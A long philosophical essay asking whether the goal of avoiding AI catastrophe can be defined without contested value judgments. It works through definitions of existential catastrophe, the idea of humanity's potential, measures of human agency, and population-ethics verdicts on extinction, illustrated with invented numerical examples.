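# Whether catastrophe avoidance can be defined without contested value judgments

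## What it would mean for catastrophe avoidance to be value-neutral

In discussions of artificial intelligence, catastrophe avoidance means preventing the worst things AI could cause: the death of everyone, machines that nobody can steer or switch off, and losses on the scale of a world war. Many of the people who work on these risks regard the goal as value-neutral, meaning roughly that nobody has to settle a moral question before adopting it. A monk, a libertarian and a Communist Party official will disagree about what a good life is and who should govern, but all three would rather stay alive and keep control of their machines. Whatever people want from the future, they are unlikely to get it if everyone is dead or nobody can control the machines. The argument is therefore that people can agree on the goal without sharing an ethics, because almost any ethics supports it, and so does self-interest.

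The best-known expression of this idea is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Other signatories include Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), in which its director, Dan Hendrycks, cited cooperation against nuclear war as the precedent.

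Such a wide range of signatories is evidence for the claim, but they signed as individuals, and no government signed. The organisers also kept the text short on purpose, and a text can win signatures by leaving out what the signers disagree about. Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn* explained that a single sentence could unite scientists who might disagree about which risks were most likely and what to do about them.

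Some people also use the claim of neutrality to keep other subjects out of AI safety. Reed Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quoted the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and a different one for making banks' AI lend fairly. An unnamed attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee said that content moderation was inherently political, while reducing the risk of bioweapons was not. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that AI safety had always covered a broad range of harms and that other people were now narrowing it. At the British AI summit of November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes does not face something existential "for her". Victor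 Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets this as asking "safety for whom?"

Nelson and Harris have a point when they object to choosing human extinction as the thing to work on first, though neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova distinguishes two ways in which values enter research: they help decide what people study, and they sometimes enter the definition of the thing studied. Putting extinction ahead of deepfakes is a value judgment of the first kind, and it doesn't change what "everyone dies" means.

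### Descriptive, evaluative and thick concepts

Some words only describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes "square", "gold", "beer" and "wombat" among its examples. Two people who share no values can still settle whether an animal is a wombat. Other words, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", almost only evaluate, and philosophers call them thin. Calling an act bad condemns it but reveals almost nothing about what happened. Thick concepts, a label that comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, both describe and evaluate. Examples are cruel, rude, generous and selfish. "Selfish" is a criticism, but it applies only when someone has put their own interests ahead of other people's.

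A thick word includes a value judgment in its meaning, which makes it useful in an argument. Segerdahl (2018) gives the examples of "murder" and "exploitation". An opponent who shows that a practice involves murder has thereby shown that people must oppose it. "Catastrophe" has a similar effect in a budget meeting. Once everyone accepts that a measure would prevent a catastrophe, nobody asks whether preventing it is desirable, and the discussion turns to cost.

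People can also refuse to use a thick word. Many avoid "lewd" and "chaste" because they reject the sexual morality behind them, and atheists have the same trouble with "blasphemous". Two people can watch the same overt sexual display, agree on every physical detail, and still disagree about whether it was lewd. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that some evaluations do follow from the facts: anyone who grants that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect has to grant that it was rude. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, everyone would have to condemn the overt sexual display, and plainly they don't have to. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but here we need only ask whether "catastrophe", "control" and "safe" are more like "wombat", "rude" or "blasphemous".

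There is a fair case that "safe" is a thick term. Phil-RISK, an EU-funded philosophy project, concluded that risk and safety are both thick concepts, which have an objective side but cannot be reduced to description alone, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Ordinary usage also suggests this, since a risk is the possibility of something undesirable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes. Engineers work with definitions that openly depend on values. An international standard quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Electropedia, the electrical engineers' standard vocabulary, defines tolerable risk in its entry *tolerable risk* (2013) as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

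### Four senses of neutrality

So a definition can contain values without causing problems, and "neutral" must mean more than one thing. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas distinguishes value-free reasoning, which excludes values, from value-neutral reasoning, which allows them but takes a balanced position among them. A fair overview of a controversy is neutral in Douglas's sense, even though it is full of judgments about what deserves space. For catastrophe avoidance, it is useful to distinguish four senses of "neutral".

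- (a) Wording: the definition of the catastrophe uses no evaluative terms.
- (b) Justification: nobody needs a value premise in order to have a reason to care about the outcome.
- (c) Agreement: values come into it, but nobody relevant disputes them.
- (d) Application: people can decide whether a particular case falls under the definition without making a disputed judgment.

Sense (b) is the most ambitious and, taken strictly, looks hopeless. According to Hume's Law, no valid argument (trivial cases aside) leads from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion. The statement "this system will kill everyone" therefore doesn't by itself imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Adding self-interest as a premise brings in a value, even if wanting to stay alive is hardly a moral theory. Alexandrova lists prudential values, which concern what is good for a person, alongside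 moral and political ones. Self-interest also doesn't cover catastrophes that happen after a person's lifetime. A seventy-year-old's wish to go on living is no reason to pay for protection against an extinction in 2150. That reason has to come from caring about grandchildren, strangers or the species, and people care about those to different degrees. The argument that almost any ethics leads to the same goal is therefore better understood as a claim in sense (c), since it relies on many different values all supporting that goal.

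Whether people dispute a value judgment is a question of fact, and the answer varies from case to case. The *Risk* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two useful examples. In the first, engineers are unsure whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. They can ground a plane that turns out to be sound, or fly one that turns out to be defective. Preferring the first mistake is a value judgment, but hardly anybody disputes it. In the second, toxicologists have inconclusive evidence that a chemical harms people. Regulators face the same kind of choice between two mistakes, but industry, campaigners and governments disagree about how much evidence is enough. An objection that a definition of catastrophe relies on contested values must therefore show both that the definition contains value judgments and that somebody rejects them.

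Sense (d) is distinct from the others, as driving rules show. The rule "drive at a reasonable speed" passes (c) because everyone agrees that people should not drive unreasonably fast. It fails (d) because a motorist and a police officer can agree on the rule and the speedometer reading and still disagree about whether the motorist broke it. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour passes (d), but somebody had to choose 50 over 40, and that choice traded lives against journey times. Engineers acknowledge the same difficulty. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes in its safety definition for electrical energy storage that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". Established industries can base those decisions on long practice, but AI has no such practice yet. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that society has not accepted any risk tolerances for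 AI, which leaves developers free to set their own.

### How "every human dies" fares

The plainest definition of a catastrophe is an event in which every human dies. This definition passes (a) and does well on (d), since whether anyone is left alive is a matter of fact. It fails (b), for Hume's reason, but comes close to passing (c). Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that some philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be bad. Still, it seems unlikely that a delegation at a summit would argue that it wouldn't be.

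People who agree on what counts as a catastrophe can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. The standard technical measure of a risk multiplies the probability of the unwanted event by its severity, which analysts commonly measure in deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-year halt to the largest AI projects would cut the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent. With about eight billion people alive, the halt would save 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 lives in expectation, or 80 million. It would also mean losing the medicines and income that the projects would have produced in those ten years. One official supports the halt because of the 80 million. Another accepts every figure but gives more weight to patients who are ill now than to a one-point cut in the chance of extinction. A third says 80 million is far too low because it leaves out everyone who would be born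 later if humanity survived. None of the three has made a factual mistake or misunderstood what "every human dies" means.

The 2023 statement has the same structure. It combines a descriptive word, "extinction," with a value judgment, "should be a global priority," without specifying how much the signers would give up for that priority. A physicist who would accept only a small research budget and one who would accept a worldwide ban could both sign in good faith.

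An evaluative definition, such as "the loss of most of the future's value", does not remove the disagreement either. Greaves observes that under such a definition, people with different values agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree about which events are catastrophes, whereas under a descriptive definition they agree on the events but disagree about how bad they are.

Some value-laden definitions still do very well on (c). Alexandrova's example is children's well-being. "Well-being" is clearly an evaluative term, yet good measures of it pick out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, which is good according to each of the main theories of well-being. Alexandrova specifies that these are the theories entertained in the contemporary West, and only "hopes" that the measures hold up on all of them. The agreement can also fail without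 warning. Higher income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether a government finds that growth makes its citizens better off depends on the measure it picked.

### What rival states need from a definition

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that humanity is unlikely to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by much without international coordination. If that is right, much depends on whether governments that distrust each other's values can agree on what "catastrophe" means. An American negotiator may suspect that the Chinese term *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, also includes censorship. A Chinese negotiator may suspect that Western definitions are political too. Western scholars also disagree about what AI safety includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), for example, opposes any sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other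 risks.

Some cooperation requires overlapping interests but no common philosophy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but still share information on aviation safety. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a similar argument that countries with different ethical principles can cooperate if they concentrate on practical issues and identify where they really need to agree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement on results without agreement on the theories behind them "incompletely theorized agreement", and *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) applies this idea to AI. Wang thinks that "AI safety" already works as a boundary object, a loosely shared term that lets different communities collaborate without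 a precise definition.

A loosely defined term is adequate until somebody has to enforce an agreement that uses it. *Against racing to AGI* envisions enforceable agreements on what safe development requires, and Scott Singer (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be among the more suitable areas for joint research. Singer's criteria are technical: whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give the other side an opening to do harm. But an inspector who verifies compliance has to decide cases in another country, in front of people who would prefer a different decision. Sense (d) matters most for that job. The parties don't need (b), and (a) helps only insofar as it leads to (d).

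Another strategy is to give up on neutrality and state the shared values openly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does this by treating "People-Centered and AI for Good" as the fundamental value consensus for governing AI worldwide. Few governments would say they oppose AI for good, so the slogan meets (c). But it fails (d), because the document also criticises countries that use export controls and put their own security above global common goods, and the governments that impose such controls would be unlikely to accept that criticism as an application of the consensus.

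Each sense requires different evidence. A close reading of a definition can settle (a), and philosophical argument can test (b), but neither shows how many people disagree or whether those people matter. Surveys provide evidence on (c) among the public, and texts that governments have signed provide it among the people who negotiate treaties. Signed texts show agreement only on wording, though, because two delegations can both endorse "human control" while disagreeing about which humans should have it. The best evidence on (d) comes from regulators and companies that have had to apply a definition to an actual system.

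Alexandrova's advice for sciences with values in their definitions is reasonable here too: make the hidden value judgments explicit, check whether the result survives disagreement about them, and if it does not, consult the people it affects. The last step works poorly between rival states. Alexandrova has in mind public deliberation like that attempted by Britain's statistics office, which asked citizens how to measure national well-being, and claims the outcome is legitimate at least among those "whose views are admissible in a democracy". Washington and Beijing already disagree about who is entitled to be consulted.

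## Definitions of existential catastrophe and the values in their wording

Alexandrova advises first making hidden value judgments explicit, which is easiest when someone has written the definition out in full. Philosophers have written out definitions of "existential catastrophe", the term that researchers on extreme risks usually use for human extinction and anything comparably bad and permanent. Greaves arranges the candidate definitions in logical rather than chronological order. Definitions later in that order cover more of the cases that worry researchers, mostly by adding evaluative words.

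### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults in it. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and there is no point planning against an extinction that comes as late as physics permits. Second, the species may be the wrong thing to track. If people's descendants evolve so far that biologists would call them a new species, *Homo sapiens* will have disappeared without anyone being harmed. Where the descendants live doesn't matter either, since settlers on other planets could carry on after Earth became uninhabitable. The revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

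Greaves classes this as purely descriptive, but that depends on what "premature" means. If it only means early, say before the year 2200, the word is descriptive. In ordinary use it means earlier than something ought to happen, as with a premature death, and applying it then requires knowing how long humanity ought to last. The philosopher James Lenman doubts that a species has a natural lifespan in this sense. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari summarises the point by saying that the present is humanity's childhood if people survive for another million years, and its old age if they die out tomorrow. Treaty drafters could avoid the problem by naming a date.

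The definition includes the words "intelligent" and "sentient" for a moral reason. Greaves regards intelligence and sentience as the properties that make the loss of humanity worse than the loss of another species, even from an impartial standpoint. Both words are still descriptive, so the definition satisfies sense (a), which requires wording free of evaluative terms.

Defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is too narrow, because it leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilization might never return. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought,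 adds the case of a superintelligent AI that takes all power and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

The cases would all be about as bad as extinction, which is the benchmark Greaves uses. This benchmark brings a value judgment into the definition. It also works only if early extinction is itself enormously bad, which some theories of population ethics deny.

A direct definition is that an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody can apply this definition in time. If a dictator takes over the world, observers will want to call the takeover a catastrophe, but it may not have been one if the regime collapses ten years later. The definition also covers events that hardly anyone would call catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road, which changes who is later born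 and so leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Helping the pedestrian would then count as an existential catastrophe. People with identical values would still face these difficulties, because they come from ignorance of the future.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, avoid them by using expected value: multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. On their definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it wipes out a large share of the future's expected value. Helping the pedestrian no longer qualifies, because beforehand it was as likely to prevent a dictatorship as to cause one. Greaves prefers a version of this definition that also requires the loss to be permanent. Leaving permanence aside and simplifying the notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

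E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where E[V] is the expected value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggests that α might be 90 percent, allows that 50 percent would also be reasonable, and accepts that any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The formula also needs probabilities, and the result depends on which ones are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that a particular observer's evidence supports, and accepts that the same event can then be a catastrophe relative to one observer but not another. Two governments with the same values but different intelligence reports could then both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether a coup had been an existential catastrophe.

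Greaves also interprets "if C" as covering only what C would cause. Suppose that AI has made a world dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. When the public finds out, they will expect a much worse future. If the definition relied on that updated expectation, the discovery would itself count as a catastrophe. But the discovery wouldn't make the regime any more permanent, so the catastrophe remains the takeover.

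After those repairs, the main evaluative term left is V. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, value means "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". The definition is therefore very easy to accept, because a monk and an economist can each put in what they care about, but their both accepting it is little evidence that they agree on anything.

### Two readings of "potential"

Most definitions in the literature refer to lost potential rather than lost value. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept, wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had changed the second part to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Adding "desirable" made the definition openly evaluative, but it also fixed a real fault, since humanity has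 the potential for torture and genocide too and nobody should mourn the loss of that.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe without explicitly evaluative words, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes this definition, along with Ord's "deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the possible futures determine that potential. But Ord uses evaluative words when he explains the definition. He writes that losing our potential means getting locked into "a bad set of futures", and he describes a permanent dystopia as a world with "little or no value".

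Because "potential" is undefined, it could mean the best future still possible, or the average over all possible futures weighted by probability. Greaves separates the two with a case called "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have around a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it.

In an example with invented values, the open future that humanity had before the takeover is worth 100, life under the dictatorship is worth 2, and extinction is worth 0. After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, because people could overthrow the regime and get the open future back. If potential means the value of the best possible future, humanity has lost none. But with a 1 percent chance of overthrow, expected value has fallen to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, a loss of 97 percent,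 which is nearly as bad as extinction.

Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. On the best-possible reading, near-certain tyranny involves no loss of potential, and it is hard to see the appeal of such a definition. Potential in this sense might also never fall, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity down to the last atom. Ord considers a further option in a note, which is the expected value of the future assuming that humanity acts as well as it can. But a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because people will not act as well as they can, so this assumption excludes cases that the definition is meant to cover. If Greaves is right, leaving "potential" undefined only postpones the question of what is valuable.

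People could dispute my figure of 2 for life under the dictatorship if someone used it in a real assessment. The table shows the results for three observers who agree on every fact about the regime, including its odds of survival, but rate life under it differently.

| Value of life under the dictatorship | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Catastrophe if α is 90%? |
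|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.98 | 97.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 30.7 | 69.3% | Yes | No |
| 60 | 60.4 | 39.6% | No | No |

The observer who chose 60 might care more about order and prosperity than about political freedom, or might work for the regime.

Small differences in the value assigned to life under the regime can also matter. Cotton-Barratt and Ord hold that if the hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of its remaining expected value. That is true if life under the regime is worth 0, because expected value falls from 1 to 0. If life under the regime is worth 2, expected value falls from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, and there is no second catastrophe even with α at 50 percent.

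Borderline cases like these would rarely come up if every likely future were either wonderful or nearly worthless. Bostrom has remarked that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that futures do divide this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they probably don't. A permanent world dictator, for example, could produce a society anywhere between the best and the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. If likely futures are spread across this range, the choice of α strongly affects which ones count as existential catastrophes, and people with different values will have reasons to want it higher or lower.

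### What a descriptive definition would gain

Of the definitions so far, Greaves counts as purely descriptive only those that refer to extinction, and these leave out dictatorship and collapse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested in correspondence that a descriptive definition might still be worth having. Some scientific settings discourage evaluative language, and a descriptive definition works differently when people disagree about values.

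Greaves is not convinced by either reason. Scientists can use an evaluative concept to choose their topic and then study particular events, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, in non-evaluative terms. People will also disagree whichever definition is chosen. The choice only affects whether they argue over which events are catastrophes or over how bad those events are, and Greaves thinks neither argument is clearly more useful.

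To make an evaluative definition more descriptive, one can replace or supplement "loss of value" with a description that one believes picks out the important real cases. Greaves notes that doing this relies on one's own values and beliefs about the world. Someone with different beliefs may find that the description misses what matters most.

The word "permanent" in a definition of existential catastrophe can be understood without a moral theory, but the reason for including it is a belief about which disasters are realistic. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that of human extinction. Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes this case,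 and Greaves thinks one might well want that, because the real dangers don't look like this. A person who expected brief but enormous suffering would want the word taken out.

The same method could produce a descriptive clause that defines dictatorship as one government controlling the whole world, with no group having the means to remove it. The observer who rated life under the regime at 2 and the one who rated it at 60 could then agree that the event had happened. This is an advantage for an agreement that relies on inspectors, who could establish that a government was approaching that position while the parties still argued about how terrible it would be. On this point, the case for descriptive wording seems stronger than Greaves allows. But the observer who chose 60 would have little reason to sign the agreement.

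### Survival, civilization and agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines existential catastrophe in partly descriptive terms and includes more than extinction. It divides existential catastrophe into three endpoints: the death of every living human, the permanent loss of the capacity needed for a viable civilization, and the permanent loss of "meaningful human agency", that is, people's influence over where civilization goes.

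Survival is the most descriptive endpoint a definition can use, but even so, Sienicki and Sienicki call human extinction existential only on the assumption that no successors would carry on what mattered about humanity's future. They set no numerical threshold for civilizational collapse, and leave each assessor to specify which functions matter and how much restoration would be enough. An assessor could count power stations, vaccine factories and literate adults without making a moral judgment, but would need to make one to decide how many are enough for a civilization to be "viable".

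Agency is harder to define. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They represent it as a number between 0, for no meaningful agency, and 1, for strong human influence, but acknowledge that this scale is uncalibrated and does not specify how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. They also acknowledge that whether a loss of agency is existential depends on normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

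Parts of human agency can be measured without contested value judgments. Researchers could record whether a legislature can change an AI system's objectives, how long a shutdown takes, how often officials overrule the system's recommendations, and whether anyone could replace the system. Combining these measurements into one number requires a value judgment. For example, in an imaginary society of 1,000 people, ten can overrule the AI on everything (a score of 1) and the other 990 have no influence (a score of 0), so the average is 0.01. In a second society of the same size, everybody has a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.2. By the average, the second society has twenty times as much human agency. But if the priority is that some human can always stop the AI, the relevant figure is the highest individual score, which is 1 in the first society and 0.2 in the second. An assessor could not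 decide which formula to use by collecting more data about either society.

If no human has any influence over anything, the average and the maximum are both zero, so the choice of formula doesn't matter. People with different politics could therefore probably agree that total disempowerment had occurred, even if they couldn't agree on how close a real country was to it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate what has happened from the probability of recovering from it, and they do not consider a loss irreversible just because recovery is unlikely. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no "realistic" means of regaining influence. The dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape is therefore an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition as soon as it takes over, but on the three-endpoint definition the classification depends on whether a 1 percent chance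 counts as realistic. The three-endpoint definition still relies on the concept of potential, since collapse and disempowerment count as existential only when they permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential.

### Technological utopia and open options

The best-known criticism of the standard definitions came from Cremer and Kemp, then researchers at the field's main centres in Oxford and Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing approaches to studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose. In a later version, they trace the definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (which sees value in moving beyond human biology), total utilitarianism (which seeks the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (which puts effects on the far future first). Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the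 Great Sea of Life*, likewise describe the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

Bostrom's work is the clearest example of a definition that depends on a contested value judgment. Cremer and Kemp report that his list of existential risks includes a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore fall into the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, a classification many people would reject.

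Ord's wording is more abstract, but he makes a similar point in his book. He argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its current state, merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares, in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, to parents choosing not to educate their child. The comparison helps only readers who already believe that humanity has something like an adulthood ahead of it, which Lenman doubts.

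The evidence that hardly anybody shares these values is thinner. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of them men. These figures suggest that few people hold all of these values, but they don't show how many would reject the definition, since people might accept it for other reasons. Ord gave five such reasons in a 2019 talk: the harm to people alive now, the loss of the future, a debt to past generations, the virtue of prudence, and humanity's possibly unique place in the universe. Cremer and Kemp respond that such reasons explain why people with different moral theories should worry about extinction, but are not enough to support strong longtermism. They seem right, since a debt to past generations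 is a reason to preserve their poems and temples, but hardly a reason to regard a technological plateau as a catastrophe.

A better reply from defenders of "potential" is that the word means keeping options open. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as collapsing "the vast realm of futures currently open to us" into a few poor ones. He argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low, and then take as long as it needs for a "long reflection" on which future would be best. On this view, nobody has to decide now whether a galactic civilization would be better than a quiet life in villages.

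Maheshwari points out that if humanity's potential is the set of all possible futures, extinction would be bad partly because it prevents future genocides, which is absurd. Counting only the good futures avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide which futures are good. Cremer and Kemp make the same objection to the plan of securing humanity first and reflecting later, since people need some idea of which futures are worth keeping before they can tell whether they have secured them. "Existential security" already requires avoiding dystopias, so people must decide what a dystopia is before the long reflection starts.

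People dispute real cases of closing options in the same way. Ord describes the futures open to a permanently ruined civilization as "meager". Cremer and Kemp answer that it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality would find a long future without industry abhorrent. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", as Convergence Analysis quotes them, include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. A believer who is certain of that religion would think humanity had finally got things right, and would see no merit in keeping false alternatives open. Wanting to keep options open makes most sense to people who think they might be wrong, or who think later generations are entitled to choose for themselves. These attractive views are moral and political.

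Preserving some options can also mean closing others. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. The government would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which the essay counts as a 5 percent loss in the value of the future. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has a value of 95. Someone who thought the lost diversity and freedom were worth less than 1 percent of the future's value would accept. The aim of keeping options open doesn't determine which choice is right, because refusing the government risks closing every option and accepting it would certainly close some.

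The principle's political content becomes clear when people turn it into policy. Under "Keeping our options open", *Better Futures*, also from Forethought, includes proposals to prevent autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, make commitments explicitly temporary, and slow the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. A one-party state would probably see the proposal to prevent autocracy as taking sides.

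Cremer and Kemp would rather separate the two subjects, with scientists studying what could cause extinction or global catastrophe, and philosophers and the public debating whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are worth having. They concede that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, and that almost no one would want to live in some futures, such as a nuclear winter. As a first step, they suggest listing dystopias that most theories of value reject. This seeks agreement in sense (c) and doesn't require neutral wording. They also say, in Bostrom's favour, that a definition that states its values openly is easier to reject or counterbalance than an abstract one that hides them.

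Many people might still support openness as their second choice. A theocrat and a liberal who each fear that the other will permanently determine the future can both prefer that nobody does, even if neither values open options for their own sake. Their agreement would last only as long as neither expected to win.

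## Suffering, animals and digital minds in the definition of catastrophe

People who cannot agree on which futures to keep open could define catastrophe simply as the death of every human. That definition is descriptive, and almost everyone recoils from the prospect. But philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad, and those who think so disagree about why. Greaves traces the dispute to three questions: whether it matters that future people never get to live, how to weigh suffering against happiness, and how to count the harm that humans do to other species.

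The disagreement is clearest when nobody suffers in the catastrophe itself. Suppose every human dies tonight, instantly in their sleep, without warning. Suppose also, with invented figures, that humanity's future would otherwise have held 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that a world without people is worth 0.

### Four verdicts on a painless extinction

A population axiology is a theory of how good outcomes are when they differ in who exists and how many exist. The simplest is the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If happiness and suffering count equally, the future is worth 100 − 10 = 90, and extinction loses all of it. Little of that loss is the welfare of the people who die tonight. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another ten million years, and the eight billion alive now are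 less than 0.002 percent of that total. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that the difference between 99 percent of people dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody. On these views, extinction harms the people it kills, unless Epicurus was right that death cannot harm the person who dies, but it doesn't harm people who are never born, because they never exist to miss out. If people alive today would have had 5 of the 100 units of happiness and 1 of the 10 units of suffering, painless extinction is a net loss of 4 units rather than 90.

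Many people who hold such views add that it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable. In the crudest version, the happiness of future people counts for nothing and their suffering counts in full. The future is then worth 5 − 10 = −5, so extinction is slightly better. Theories of this kind have well-known problems. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Greaves's finding that it is remarkably difficult to turn neutrality about creating happy people into an acceptable theory.

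The total view and person-affecting views differ most over an extinction in which nobody is killed. If people came to prefer AI companions, stopped having children, and died out peacefully by 2150, a person-affecting theorist would have nothing to object to, provided the last generation didn't mind. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who held something like the total view, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

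Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If suffering counts fifteen times as much, a future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is worth 100 − 15 × 10 = −50, so extinction, at 0, is better. Extinction is better at any weight above ten, because the future holds ten times as much happiness as suffering. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) calls this weight a "normative exchange rate". By their reasoning, preventing extinction is worthwhile only for someone who expects the ratio of happiness to suffering to be higher than their own exchange rate. Two people who both forecast a ratio of ten to one could still reach opposite conclusions because their exchange rates differ, and a better forecast wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

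Sotala and Gloor describe some people's intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and the idea, which they find in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness is simply the absence of suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, doubts that anything has positive value at all. He argues that neither "risk" nor "disaster" is the right word for the mere absence of happy lives. In his view, a lifeless planet is not a disaster, even if it stays lifeless.

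Counting harm to other species can make extinction the better outcome even if suffering gets no special weight. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to the United Nations figure that Sotala and Gloor cite. If future farming would cause 120 units of animal suffering, the total is 90 − 120 = −30, and extinction is again better. Greaves notes that some people reach this conclusion on total utilitarian grounds. The dispute is partly factual, since meat grown from cells might make factory farms obsolete, and Baumann (2017) mentions the argument that human expansion has reduced wild animal suffering by destroying habitats. But settling these facts would still leave a value judgment about how much a hen's pain counts against a person's pleasure.

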